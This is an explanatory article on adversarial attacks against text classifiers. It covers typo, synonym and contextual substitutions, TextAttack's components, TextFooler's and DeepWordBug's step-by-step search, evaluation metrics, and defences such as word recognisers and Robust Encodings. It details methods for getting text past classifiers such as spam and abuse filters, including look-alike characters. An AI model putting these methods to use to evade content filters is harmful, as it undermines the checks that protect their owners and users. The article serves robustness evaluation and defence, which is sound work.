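# Typo, synonym and contextual attacks on text classifiers: three threat models for robustness evaluation

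## Adversarial text and threat models

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "spam". Companies use them to filter mail, sort reviews and flag abusive comments. People can write text that a classifier mislabels, by accident or on purpose, and researchers have studied deliberate attempts for over twenty years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites demonstrations from 2004 of attacks on linear classifiers in spam filters.

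Most of this work alters the words of a text in one of three ways. A typo attack changes characters inside words so that they look misspelled. A synonym attack replaces words with entries from a fixed resource, such as a thesaurus or a table of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another). A contextual attack replaces words with those proposed by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in a hidden word from the words around it. To test a classifier, evaluators alter the input with one of these attacks and check whether the answer changes. The resulting score depends heavily on which attack they choose and how they set it up.

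### What a classifier returns

For each input, a classifier computes a confidence score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores are usually scaled to add up to 1, so a sentiment classifier might return 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative". High confidence does not guarantee a correct answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a masked language model from 2018, that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

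For most classifiers of this kind, a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into subword tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually remain single tokens, while rare or misspelled words are split into several. So "sweet" would probably stay whole, but "swet" might become "s" and "wet", which gives the model a token unrelated to the original word. Replacing "sweet" with "lovely" does not cause this kind of split.

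Splitting text into tokens can also cause errors in attack software. A program that edits the tokens instead of the original text can replace a piece of a word with a whole word. Morris and colleagues give the example of "aren't" becoming "aren'too". Their own software avoids this by editing the original text.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add that the input must be designed to force an error. An honest user's typo does not qualify under this definition, even if it causes the same error. Carlini and colleagues also note that many papers require the model to have classified the original input correctly, while some count any change of answer.

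Adversarial attacks on text grew out of work on images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text has no equivalent, because a word either changes or it doesn't. An attack on text therefore needs another way to ensure that the original label is still correct for the altered version, a property called validity.

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues call these parts goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the NIST taxonomy uses the same headings.

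An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that this distinction disappears when there are only two labels, but the direction of the error can still matter. A spammer gains when the filter passes spam as legitimate mail and gains nothing from the opposite error, so a test that pools both errors doesn't show the filter's owner how often an attack gets spam through.

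Knowledge runs from full access to the model's parameters down to seeing only the label it outputs.

As for permitted changes, some limit has to exist, since an attacker who may rewrite the whole text can simply write a different review. The usual limit is a distance: the altered text must lie within some small distance of the original, on the assumption that small changes leave the correct label alone. All the altered versions that a threat model allows make up the perturbation set. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, build it word by word. If a sentence $x$ consists of words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and $B(x_i)$ is the set of allowed forms of word $x_i$ (normally including the word itself), then

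$$B(x) = \{(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i \in B(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The number of possible altered versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts $(T+1)^W - 1$ of them for a text with $W$ words and $T$ possible replacements per word. A nine-word sentence with five replacements per word has 10,077,695 altered versions, so testing them all is impractical.

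An evaluator needs a threat model even when no attacker is expected. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also give a reason to search for errors deliberately. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

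### One sentence, three alterations

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, apply each kind of change to the same sentence:

| Version | Sentence | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy. | none |
| Typo | I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy. | 2 of 9 |
| Synonym | I watch a smart, sweet and naughty romantic comedy. | 1 of 9 |
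| Contextual | We watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic teleplay. | 2 of 9 |

Most readers easily correct "swet adn" to "sweet and". "Naughty" is a possible synonym of "playful" but suggests a somewhat different film. "Teleplay" fits grammatically but removes the information that the film is a comedy.

Researchers classify these attacks differently. Chen and colleagues call typos "char-level" changes and reserve "word-level" for changes that replace whole words, as synonym and contextual attacks do. A paper that reports "word-level robustness" has therefore probably not tested typos. But typo attacks also select and alter one word at a time. Roth and colleagues group changes to characters, subwords, words and phrases into one class, token-modification attacks, which edit a text piece by piece and keep its structure. They think sorting attacks by the size of the altered piece exaggerates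 the differences, because many attacks differ in only one component.

### The four components of an attack

TextAttack, an open-source Python library that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, included 16 published attacks rebuilt from four types of shared components. The goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded. The constraints limit which altered texts are acceptable, for example by capping the number of changed words or requiring a replacement to be the same part of speech. The transformation generates candidate alterations. The search method selects which candidates to send to the victim model, the classifier under attack, and in what order.

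The transformation and constraints together define the perturbation set, and the search method determines how thoroughly the attacker explores it. Three well-known attacks show how much typo, synonym and contextual attacks have in common: the typo attack DeepWordBug (Gao et al., 2018), the synonym attack TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) and the contextual attack BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020).

| Component | DeepWordBug (typo) | TextFooler (synonym) | BAE (contextual) |
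|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong label, or a chosen one | any wrong label | any wrong label |
| Constraints | cap on character edits | closeness of word vectors, same part of speech, sentence similarity | sentence similarity |
| Transformation | insert, delete, substitute or swap characters | nearby entries in a table of word vectors | BERT's proposals for the hidden word |
| Search | greedy, with importance ranking | greedy, with importance ranking | greedy, with importance ranking |

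In Morris and colleagues' table, eight of the 16 attacks use greedy search with importance ranking, and three more use a simpler greedy search. All of them leave stopwords such as "the" and "and" unchanged.

Splitting attacks up like this also shows what drives a high success rate. In 2020 Yoo and colleagues ran synonym attacks on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, using the same greedy search each time and changing only the source of synonyms and the accompanying constraints. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of inputs with word vectors, 54.3% with the lexical database WordNet, and 91.9% with another database, HowNet. A reader who saw only the 33.7% and the 91.9%, in separate papers, might well conclude that the second team had a much better algorithm or a much weaker classifier.

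TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, since a higher success rate may come from looser constraints. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly states that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and are not comparable across threat models.

### Greedy search, step by step

In an example with invented scores, a classifier labels the sentence "a warm and funny film" positive with confidence 0.94. The attacker first hides each word in turn, skipping stopwords, and records how far the confidence in "positive" falls.

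| Hidden word | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| warm | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The attacker ranks the words by the size of the fall in confidence, so it starts with "funny". Suppose the transformation produces "amusing", "humorous" and "comical", and the three resulting sentences score 0.83, 0.72 and 0.58. The attacker chooses "comical", which lowers the confidence most. The label is still positive at 0.58, so the attacker moves to "warm", keeping "comical" in place. "Heartfelt" gives 0.66, "balmy" 0.52 and "cordial" 0.41. "Cordial" flips the label because it brings the score for "positive" below 0.5, so the search stops at "a cordial and comical film" without trying to replace "film".

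The attacker queried the victim model ten times: once for the original, three times for the ranking and six times for replacements. With three candidates for each of three words, the perturbation set contains 63 altered sentences, and the attacker tried six of them.

This becomes a typo attack if only the candidates change, say to "fnny" and "funy". A contextual attack would hide "funny" and use a masked language model to fill the gap, perhaps with "short" or "romantic". The families differ in where the replacements come from, but the ranking, the order of work and the stopping rule can stay the same.

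To hide a word, Gao and colleagues replace it with a placeholder for an unknown word, while Jin and colleagues delete it. Ranking the words only once requires less computation than a simpler greedy search, which reconsiders every word after each replacement. With a single ranking, computation grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

Yoo and colleagues measured how much the shortcut lowers the attack's success rate. On their BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with replacements drawn from word vectors, ranking by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of inputs with an average of 189 queries. The plainer search succeeded on 39.5% with an average of 810. The strongest method, particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts at once, succeeded on 47.2% with an average of 20,279.

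They also tried taking the words in random order to see how much the ranking mattered. The ranking contributed about 4 percentage points when the replacements came from word vectors, less than half a point with WordNet, and nearly 20 points with HowNet.

Reports of an attack's success rate therefore need to include its query budget. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows 200 queries per input for generating training data quickly and 2,000 for evaluation.

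A failed greedy search does little to prove that a model is robust, because the search skips some combinations of substitutions. The attacker in the example committed to "comical" early and never tried "humorous" together with "cordial". On another sentence, the skipped combination might have been the only one that worked. Jones and colleagues use the term robust accuracy for the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly in every version in the perturbation set. Accuracy under a greedy attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound may be loose.

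### Measuring the result

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a version that the victim model misclassifies. If an attacker attacks 200 reviews and finds such a version for 150, the rate is 75%.

Perturbation degree measures how much of the text has changed, either as the number of changed words divided by the total number of words, or as the number of changed characters divided by the total number of characters. Chen and colleagues count character changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

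Counting changed words and counting character edits can give very different figures for the same text. In "I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy", two of the nine words (22%) have changed. "Swet" takes one character edit and "adn" takes two, for a total of three edits, or about 6% of the original's 51 characters, including spaces and punctuation. Chen and colleagues use the character count for typos by malicious attackers and the word count for typos by ordinary users, so "10%" in their results refers to characters in the first case and words in the second.

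A success rate records only whether some version worked. To find out how a model copes with altered text in general, Chen and colleagues report two scores over many versions of each input. The worst-case score is the share of inputs for which the model classifies every tested version correctly. For the average score, one takes the share of versions classified correctly for each input and then the mean over all inputs. Suppose an evaluator tests four reviews in five altered versions each:

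| Review | Versions classified correctly | Every version correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | yes |
| B | 4 of 5 | no |
| C | 4 of 5 | no |
| D | 3 of 5 | no |

The average score is 80% and the worst-case score is 25%. If the model had classified all four originals correctly, an attacker using these versions would have a success rate of 75%.

A classifier's worst-case score on altered text can be far below its average score. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a 2019 successor to BERT, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, with at least 100 altered versions of each sentence at each level of perturbation. The model classified 95.3% of the unaltered sentences correctly. With typos in 5% of characters, placed without using any information from the model, the average score was 90.1% and the worst-case score was 35.5%. At 10% of characters the scores were 84.5% and 13.5%, and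 at 30% they were 65.5% and 0.4%.

Part of the gap between the average and worst-case scores comes from the number of versions tested. If a model got each altered version right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would get all of 100 versions right for only about 37% of inputs. Real versions of one sentence are far from independent, but adding versions to a test can still only lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, while the average score can move in either direction.

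To get one number per kind of attack, Chen and colleagues merge the scores from different perturbation degrees, with more weight on lightly altered text because it more often keeps its meaning. They start from the score at the highest degree and work downwards, at each step computing

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the score at the current degree and $V_t$ the running total. With their choice of $\beta = 0.5$, the lowest degree supplies half the weight. RoBERTa-base's merged worst-case score for typos was 21.4, and nearly 18 of those points came from the 5% level alone. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ puts more emphasis on heavily altered text. In the formula as printed it does the opposite, so an evaluator who wants that emphasis should raise $\beta$.

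## Typo attacks, which misspell words

Most published typo attacks use the same four operations: deleting a character, inserting one, replacing one, and swapping two adjacent characters. Some also repeat a character, as in "sweeet", which is a special case of insertion.

### Counting the misspellings

A single edit can turn "sweet" into 283 different strings of lowercase letters:

| Operation | Examples | Distinct results |
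|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | swet, weet | 4 |
| Swap two neighbours | sewet, swete | 3 |
| Replace a letter | swert, swret | 125 |
| Insert a letter | sweeet, swueet | 151 |

The double "e" in "sweet" lowers the counts for deletions and swaps, because deleting either "e" gives "swet" and swapping them changes nothing. Insertion offers six positions and 26 letters, or 156 combinations, but five of these are duplicates because inserting a letter just before or just after an identical one gives the same string.

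Researchers usually forbid some of these edits. Jones and colleagues keep the first and last characters of every word fixed, because psycholinguistic studies suggest that people can read words with jumbled letters if the outer ones stay in place. That rule leaves 179 variants of "sweet".

The counts multiply across a sentence, because the attacker may misspell each word independently. Under the same rule, "the movie was miserable" has 78 possible forms of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", each including the correct spelling. The size of the perturbation set is the product:

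$$|B(x)| = \prod_{i=1}^{L} |B(x_i)| = 78 \times 182 \times 78 \times 390 = 431{,}842{,}320.$$

Capping the number of misspelled words makes the set much smaller. The same sentence has 724 altered versions with at most one misspelled word and 164,842 with at most two. For the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test set, Jones and colleagues report an average of 5 million versions per sentence with a two-word cap and $10^{97}$ without a cap. They consider the larger set a strength, since a classifier that withstands all of it also withstands any smaller set within it. But the larger set includes sentences that few people would type by accident, such as their example "thae mvie wis misreable".

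### Why a misspelling misleads a classifier

Many older classifiers looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and treated all missing words as the same "unknown" word. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, points out that this makes them easy to attack. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so almost any misspelling of an important word turns it into an "unknown" word.

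A classifier that reads subword tokens receives a misspelled word as pieces, such as "s" and "wet" for "swet", and each misspelling produces a different sequence. The pieces probably carry little of the meaning of "sweet", so the classifier has to rely more on the rest of the sentence.

One might still expect pieces to be safer than a dictionary, since part of the word survives. The opposite happened when Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked four sentiment classifiers. Three were LSTMs, a kind of neural network that reads text in sequence and was common before BERT. The accuracies are percentages:

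| What the classifier reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words (LSTM) | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters (LSTM) | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters (LSTM) | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT had the best accuracy on clean text, but a single edit reduced that accuracy by almost half. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of options the attacker has. A whole-word classifier treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same "unknown" word. If the classifier processes characters or word pieces instead, each misspelling is a new input, which gives the attacker more chances to find one that works.

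The results for separate operations mostly fit this explanation. One swap reduced BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, one deletion to 59.2%, one replacement with a neighbouring key to 54.3%, and one insertion to 46.2%. A word like "miserable" allows six swaps of its inner letters but 201 insertions. The comparison between BERT and the LSTMs is weaker evidence, because BERT also has a different architecture and much more training. Comparing the word and character LSTMs is fairer, and there too the character version lost more accuracy.

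### Two early attacks

DeepWordBug uses its queries to choose which words to misspell. Gao and colleagues tried scoring each word by replacing it with "unknown", and they also tried three scores suited to models that process words in sequence. In "a warm and funny film", the head score of "funny" is the classifier's score for "a warm and funny" minus its score for "a warm and". The tail score is the score for "funny film" minus the score for "film". The third score is a weighted sum of the two.

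The attacker then works down the ranking, making one random edit in each word, until the total edit distance reaches a cap. The main experiments set the cap at 30, and a swap adds two to the distance. Any letter may change, including the first and last. The attacker does not compare several misspellings of a word, which weakens the attack only slightly against a dictionary-based model. Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit made only a small difference against such models.

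In these 2018 experiments, typos placed using the best method for scoring words cut a word-level LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets, and a character-level network's by 48%. The choice of words mattered far more than the typos themselves. On Amazon reviews, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.9% when the typos were in random words, and to 36.2% when the combined score chose the words.

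The cap of 30 single-letter edits is loose for short texts. In the spam dataset, where the average email had 190 words, 30 edits could misspell about 16% of the words. In another dataset, the average news item had only 41 words, so the same number of edits could misspell nearly three quarters of them.

Pruthi and colleagues set much tighter limits. Their attacker may edit only the inner letters of a word, may not touch stopwords or words shorter than four letters, and may replace a letter only with an adjacent one on the keyboard. The attacker tries every edit these limits allow, so 45.8% is BERT's exact robust accuracy against one-edit attacks of this kind. The two-edit figure is only an upper bound, because the search for the second edit is greedy.

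These limits also make the result harder to dismiss, because changing one letter inside a longer word rarely hides a reviewer's opinion. In a small check, readers still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews.

### Repairing the text before classification

Most misspellings are not words, so software can detect and try to correct them before the text reaches the classifier. A spelling check cannot detect a synonym attack, because every replacement is a correctly spelled word.

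The more obvious defence is to train the classifier on misspelled text. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes two ways to do this: changing a particular model's training objective to account for perturbations, and training a general-purpose model on adversarial samples. Pruthi and colleagues tried the second on BERT in 2019, with little success. BERT's accuracy under their one-edit attack was 45.8% without this training, 41.0% after training on random typos, and 47.0% after repeated training on typos that had fooled the model. The classifiers did not learn to handle attacks on words they had not seen misspelled.

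A separate word recogniser, built by Pruthi and colleagues, worked much better. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping inner letters does not change its input. It uses the whole sentence to predict the correct word at each position. Its vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for words it fails to recognise: leaving the word as it is, passing it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substituting a neutral word such as "a".

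| Fallback | Words recognised wrongly | BERT's accuracy, one edit | BERT's accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the word as it is | 10.2% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask a larger recogniser | 6.9% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Substitute "a" | 10.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best speller did not give the best protection. Substituting "a" throws away information, but it also leaves the attacker with fewer ways to influence the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Suppose an attacker produces $n$ misspelled versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ of a sentence $s$. If $W$ is the recogniser and $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input, then sensitivity is

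$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\text{distinct}\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, the sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser left unknown words unchanged and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". This means 100 misspellings gave the attacker about 30 different inputs to the classifier in the first case and about 11 in the second.

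Jones and colleagues built their 2020 defence, Robust Encodings, around the same idea. It replaces every word with a code before classification, and as far as possible gives a word and all its misspellings the same code. But different words can share a misspelling. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt", so an attacker gains nothing from typing it only if both words have the same code. Grouping all words that share a misspelling solves this problem but creates long chains. "At" and "about" share no misspelling, but they end up in the same group because "abet" shares one with each of them, and a classifier can then no longer tell "at" and "about" apart.

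Robust Encodings therefore balances two goals. Stability is high when the misspellings of a word lead to few different codes, and fidelity is high when common words keep codes of their own. For a grouping $C$ of the vocabulary,

$$\text{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|, \qquad \Phi(C) = \gamma\,\text{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C),$$

where $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$ and $|B_\pi(w_i)|$ is the number of codes its allowed forms can reach. The algorithm starts with 100,000 common words in separate groups and keeps merging the pair that improves $\Phi$ most, until no merger helps. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3. The code for each group is simply its most frequent word, which lets BERT make use of what it has already learned. A misspelling outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that matches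 nothing becomes a blank.

This design also makes exhaustive testing possible. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all the misspelled versions lead to one and the same encoded sentence, and for most of the rest there are fewer than nine. An evaluator can check each encoded sentence and obtain the exact robust accuracy over the full perturbation set. For ordinary BERT that is impractical, so Jones and colleagues used a limited search, which gives an upper bound. These are their averages over six language-understanding tasks:

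| System | Clean text | Under a limited search | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computed |
| BERT with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| BERT with Robust Encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The recogniser does much worse here than in its designers' own tests, largely because this attacker can misspell every word instead of one or two. Robust Encodings withstands the attack but loses 10.1 points of accuracy on clean text. On these averages, it gives more correct answers than plain BERT once roughly 13% of inputs come from an attacker this strong. A spam filter might receive that high a share, but a company that sorts product reviews may never do so.

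The guarantee also covers only the edits its designers planned for. Jones and colleagues built a second encoding for attackers who can rearrange the inner letters of each word freely. This attack lowered BERT's average accuracy to 15.7%, while the second encoding had a robust accuracy of 81.4%. They expect the framework to extend to synonyms, but they tested it only on misspellings.

### Results on newer models

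Many classifiers are now general-purpose language models that receive the labels in a prompt. Recent studies of these models mostly use random typos instead of searching for the most damaging one, so their results are closer to an average than a worst-case score and will look milder than the figures from 2018 to 2020.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. The program replaces letters with ones from neighbouring keys, and swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. It picks words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one. It leaves numbers alone because changing them could change the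 correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, setting the number of typos at 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words. At the lowest rate, a nine-word sentence gets one typo. Natural language inference, the classification task in their set, was comparatively robust. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen models' accuracy barely changed at 10%, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70%. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. A classifier can often find the right label from the words left intact, but a calculation may depend on every word.

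The models also performed better on text with MulTypo's errors than on text with typos generated without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar human errors. If so, a test with random letters will overstate the harm from ordinary typos.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, July 2026) found much larger differences between models. It tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on assigning voice assistant requests to one of 60 categories, such as setting an alarm, without any examples in the prompt. Among the 28 models with more than 30% accuracy on clean text, lowercasing had no effect and removing punctuation had almost none. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Random typos lowered it the most, with reported losses from 1.3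 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

There is a problem with these figures. Ganesh and colleagues give them as percentage points, but on 500 requests each answer is worth 0.2 points, so a loss of exactly 1.3 or 25.9 points is impossible. The losses do match percentages of each model's clean accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified 312 clean requests correctly, for example, and losing four of them would be a relative loss of 1.3%. The reported losses are therefore probably relative, which changes the accuracy that remains:

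| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported loss | With typos, if the loss is in points | With typos, if the loss is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% | 38.4% |

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos. On either reading, though, Qwen2-7B-Instruct finishes within two points of that model, and on the more likely reading Qwen2-7B-Instruct is still ahead. The test used a single random set of typos, so a gap that small is weak evidence of which model is better. The 20-token limit on every model's answer may also have contributed to the DeepSeek model's poor result. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero because it used all its tokens on reasoning before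 answering.

The largest model in either study has 13 billion parameters, so neither shows how the frontier models of 2026 respond to typos. Larger models may cope well, since *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites work from 2023 in which GPT-4 showed substantial resilience to garbled text, even when the letter order was heavily disrupted. But a model that generally copes with scrambled letters could still change its label in response to a particular misspelling, which is what an attacker would look for.

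### Where typo attacks end

Some edits produce another real word. The 283 variants of "sweet" include "sweat", "sleet", "sheet" and "tweet", and the first three keep the outer letters. Strings one edit away from a short English word are much more likely to be words than strings drawn at random. Gao and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an edit will produce a real word because real words are so sparse among all possible strings, but that reasoning applies to strings drawn at random.

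Sperduti and Moreo counted how often reordering a word's inner letters produces another word, as when "from" becomes "form". Only 1,372 of the roughly 1.1 million distinct strings in the British National Corpus, about 0.12%, can turn into another entry this way. But some of them are very common, and they found 2.55 million sentences that contained one. They hid the word in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the real-word candidates. The correct word scored highest 96.58% of the time.

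The context usually shows which word the writer meant. But BERT was given an otherwise clean sentence and the position to check, and a classifier under attack has neither. A spelling checker that looks at words one by one will also accept "form", because it is a real word. Typos that produce real words belong in the test if the threat model is careless typing, but the evaluator should count them separately, because simple correction misses them and they may change the correct label. The ban on editing words under four letters prevents some of the worst cases, such as "not" becoming "now".

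Look-alike characters, such as "0" for "o" or an accented letter for a plain one, are easy to read but come from a much larger alphabet. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) replaced letters with one of their 20 nearest visual neighbours among about 65,000 characters. Even the lowest of three attack levels lowered RoBERTa's natural language inference score, measured relative to its clean score, by more than 40 points. Phonetic spellings such as "attaks" were the least harmful attack they tried, with a loss of at most 10 points at the highest level.

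A test that makes single edits using only the 26 letters misses most phonetic spellings and most look-alikes. "Attaks" is one deletion away from "attacks", but many phonetic spellings need several edits, and look-alikes use characters outside the alphabet. Robust Encodings would turn "sw3et" into a blank, because no permitted edit of any word contains a digit. An evaluator who expects deliberate evasion should therefore test look-alikes separately, whatever the result for ordinary typos.

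TextBugger, an attack that Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) designed to work against commercial services, combines typos with synonyms. For each important word, the attacker generates five candidates and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. For "foolish" these might be "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The first four are misspellings, and the fifth is a synonym taken from the word's five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. The inserted space is unusual because it turns one word into two, so no perturbation set built word by word includes it.

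In 2018, Li and colleagues reported a 100% success rate against Amazon's sentiment service on film reviews. Their attack can replace words as well as misspell them, and the rate includes any attacks that needed a synonym, so it does not measure robustness to typos alone. An evaluator can measure that by turning off the word replacements and running the attack again.

The amount of text an attack changes also matters. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a competing attack, reports that TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, and 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages. Getting past a filter doesn't help a spammer if the altered link no longer works.

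## Synonym attacks, which draw replacements from a fixed list

An attacker who replaces words with synonyms needs a resource that lists the options for each word. Researchers mostly use three such resources, and each defines a synonym differently.

WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups words that share a meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several groups. For example, "sense" shares one group with "signified" (the meaning of an expression) and another with "gumption" (sound judgment). An attacker who looks up "sense" usually takes the words in every group, because choosing the right group would require working out which meaning the sentence uses.

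HowNet, a Chinese-English database, describes each sense of a word with basic units of meaning called sememes. Attackers treat two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Words can match this way without being ordinary synonyms, which probably contributed to the much higher success rate of HowNet-based attacks in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues.

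The third resource is a table of counter-fitted word vectors. In ordinary vectors, such as GloVe, "good" and "bad" end up close together because people use both to describe the same films. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to pull known synonyms together and push antonyms apart. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) count any word within a distance of 0.5 of the original as a synonym.

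Even after this adjustment, synonyms of synonyms can differ widely in meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary at most eight neighbours and followed the links from word to word. One group of linked words contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If a defender gave every word in this group the same code, the classifier would be unable to tell "good" from "bad". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so an attacker limited to this list cannot replace them.

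### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees the victim model's labels and confidence scores but nothing inside it. The attacker works through these steps:

1. Delete each word in turn to rank the words, as in the earlier greedy search, and drop the stopwords.
2. For the highest-ranked word, find the 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. Discard any whose cosine similarity to the original word is too low. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
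3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and turn the whole sentence into a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate language model. Discard candidates that change this vector too much.
5. Query the victim model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise keep the most damaging one and move to the next word.

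In the first step, if deleting a word changes the label, the attacker adds the rise in the new label's score to the fall in the old label's score. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, the rise equals the fall, so the sum is twice the fall.

The thresholds differ between versions of the attack. Jin and colleagues set the minimum word similarity at 0.7. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran the attack with TextAttack and report a minimum of 0.5, which admits more distant words. They give the sentence threshold as 0.878. Some papers give 0.841, which is the same limit expressed as angular similarity, defined as $1 - \theta/\pi$ for two vectors at an angle $\theta$.

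The finished texts can still fall well below the sentence threshold. Against BERT on AG's News, a set of news items sorted into four topics, their average similarity to the originals was only 0.57. This is probably because the algorithm as printed compares each candidate with the partly altered text instead of the original, so several small shifts can each pass the check and add up to a large one.

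These are the 2019 results against BERT:

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Real and fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

An LSTM did even worse on IMDB, where its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. The fake-news figure combines two very different errors. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real, the error someone spreading false stories would want.

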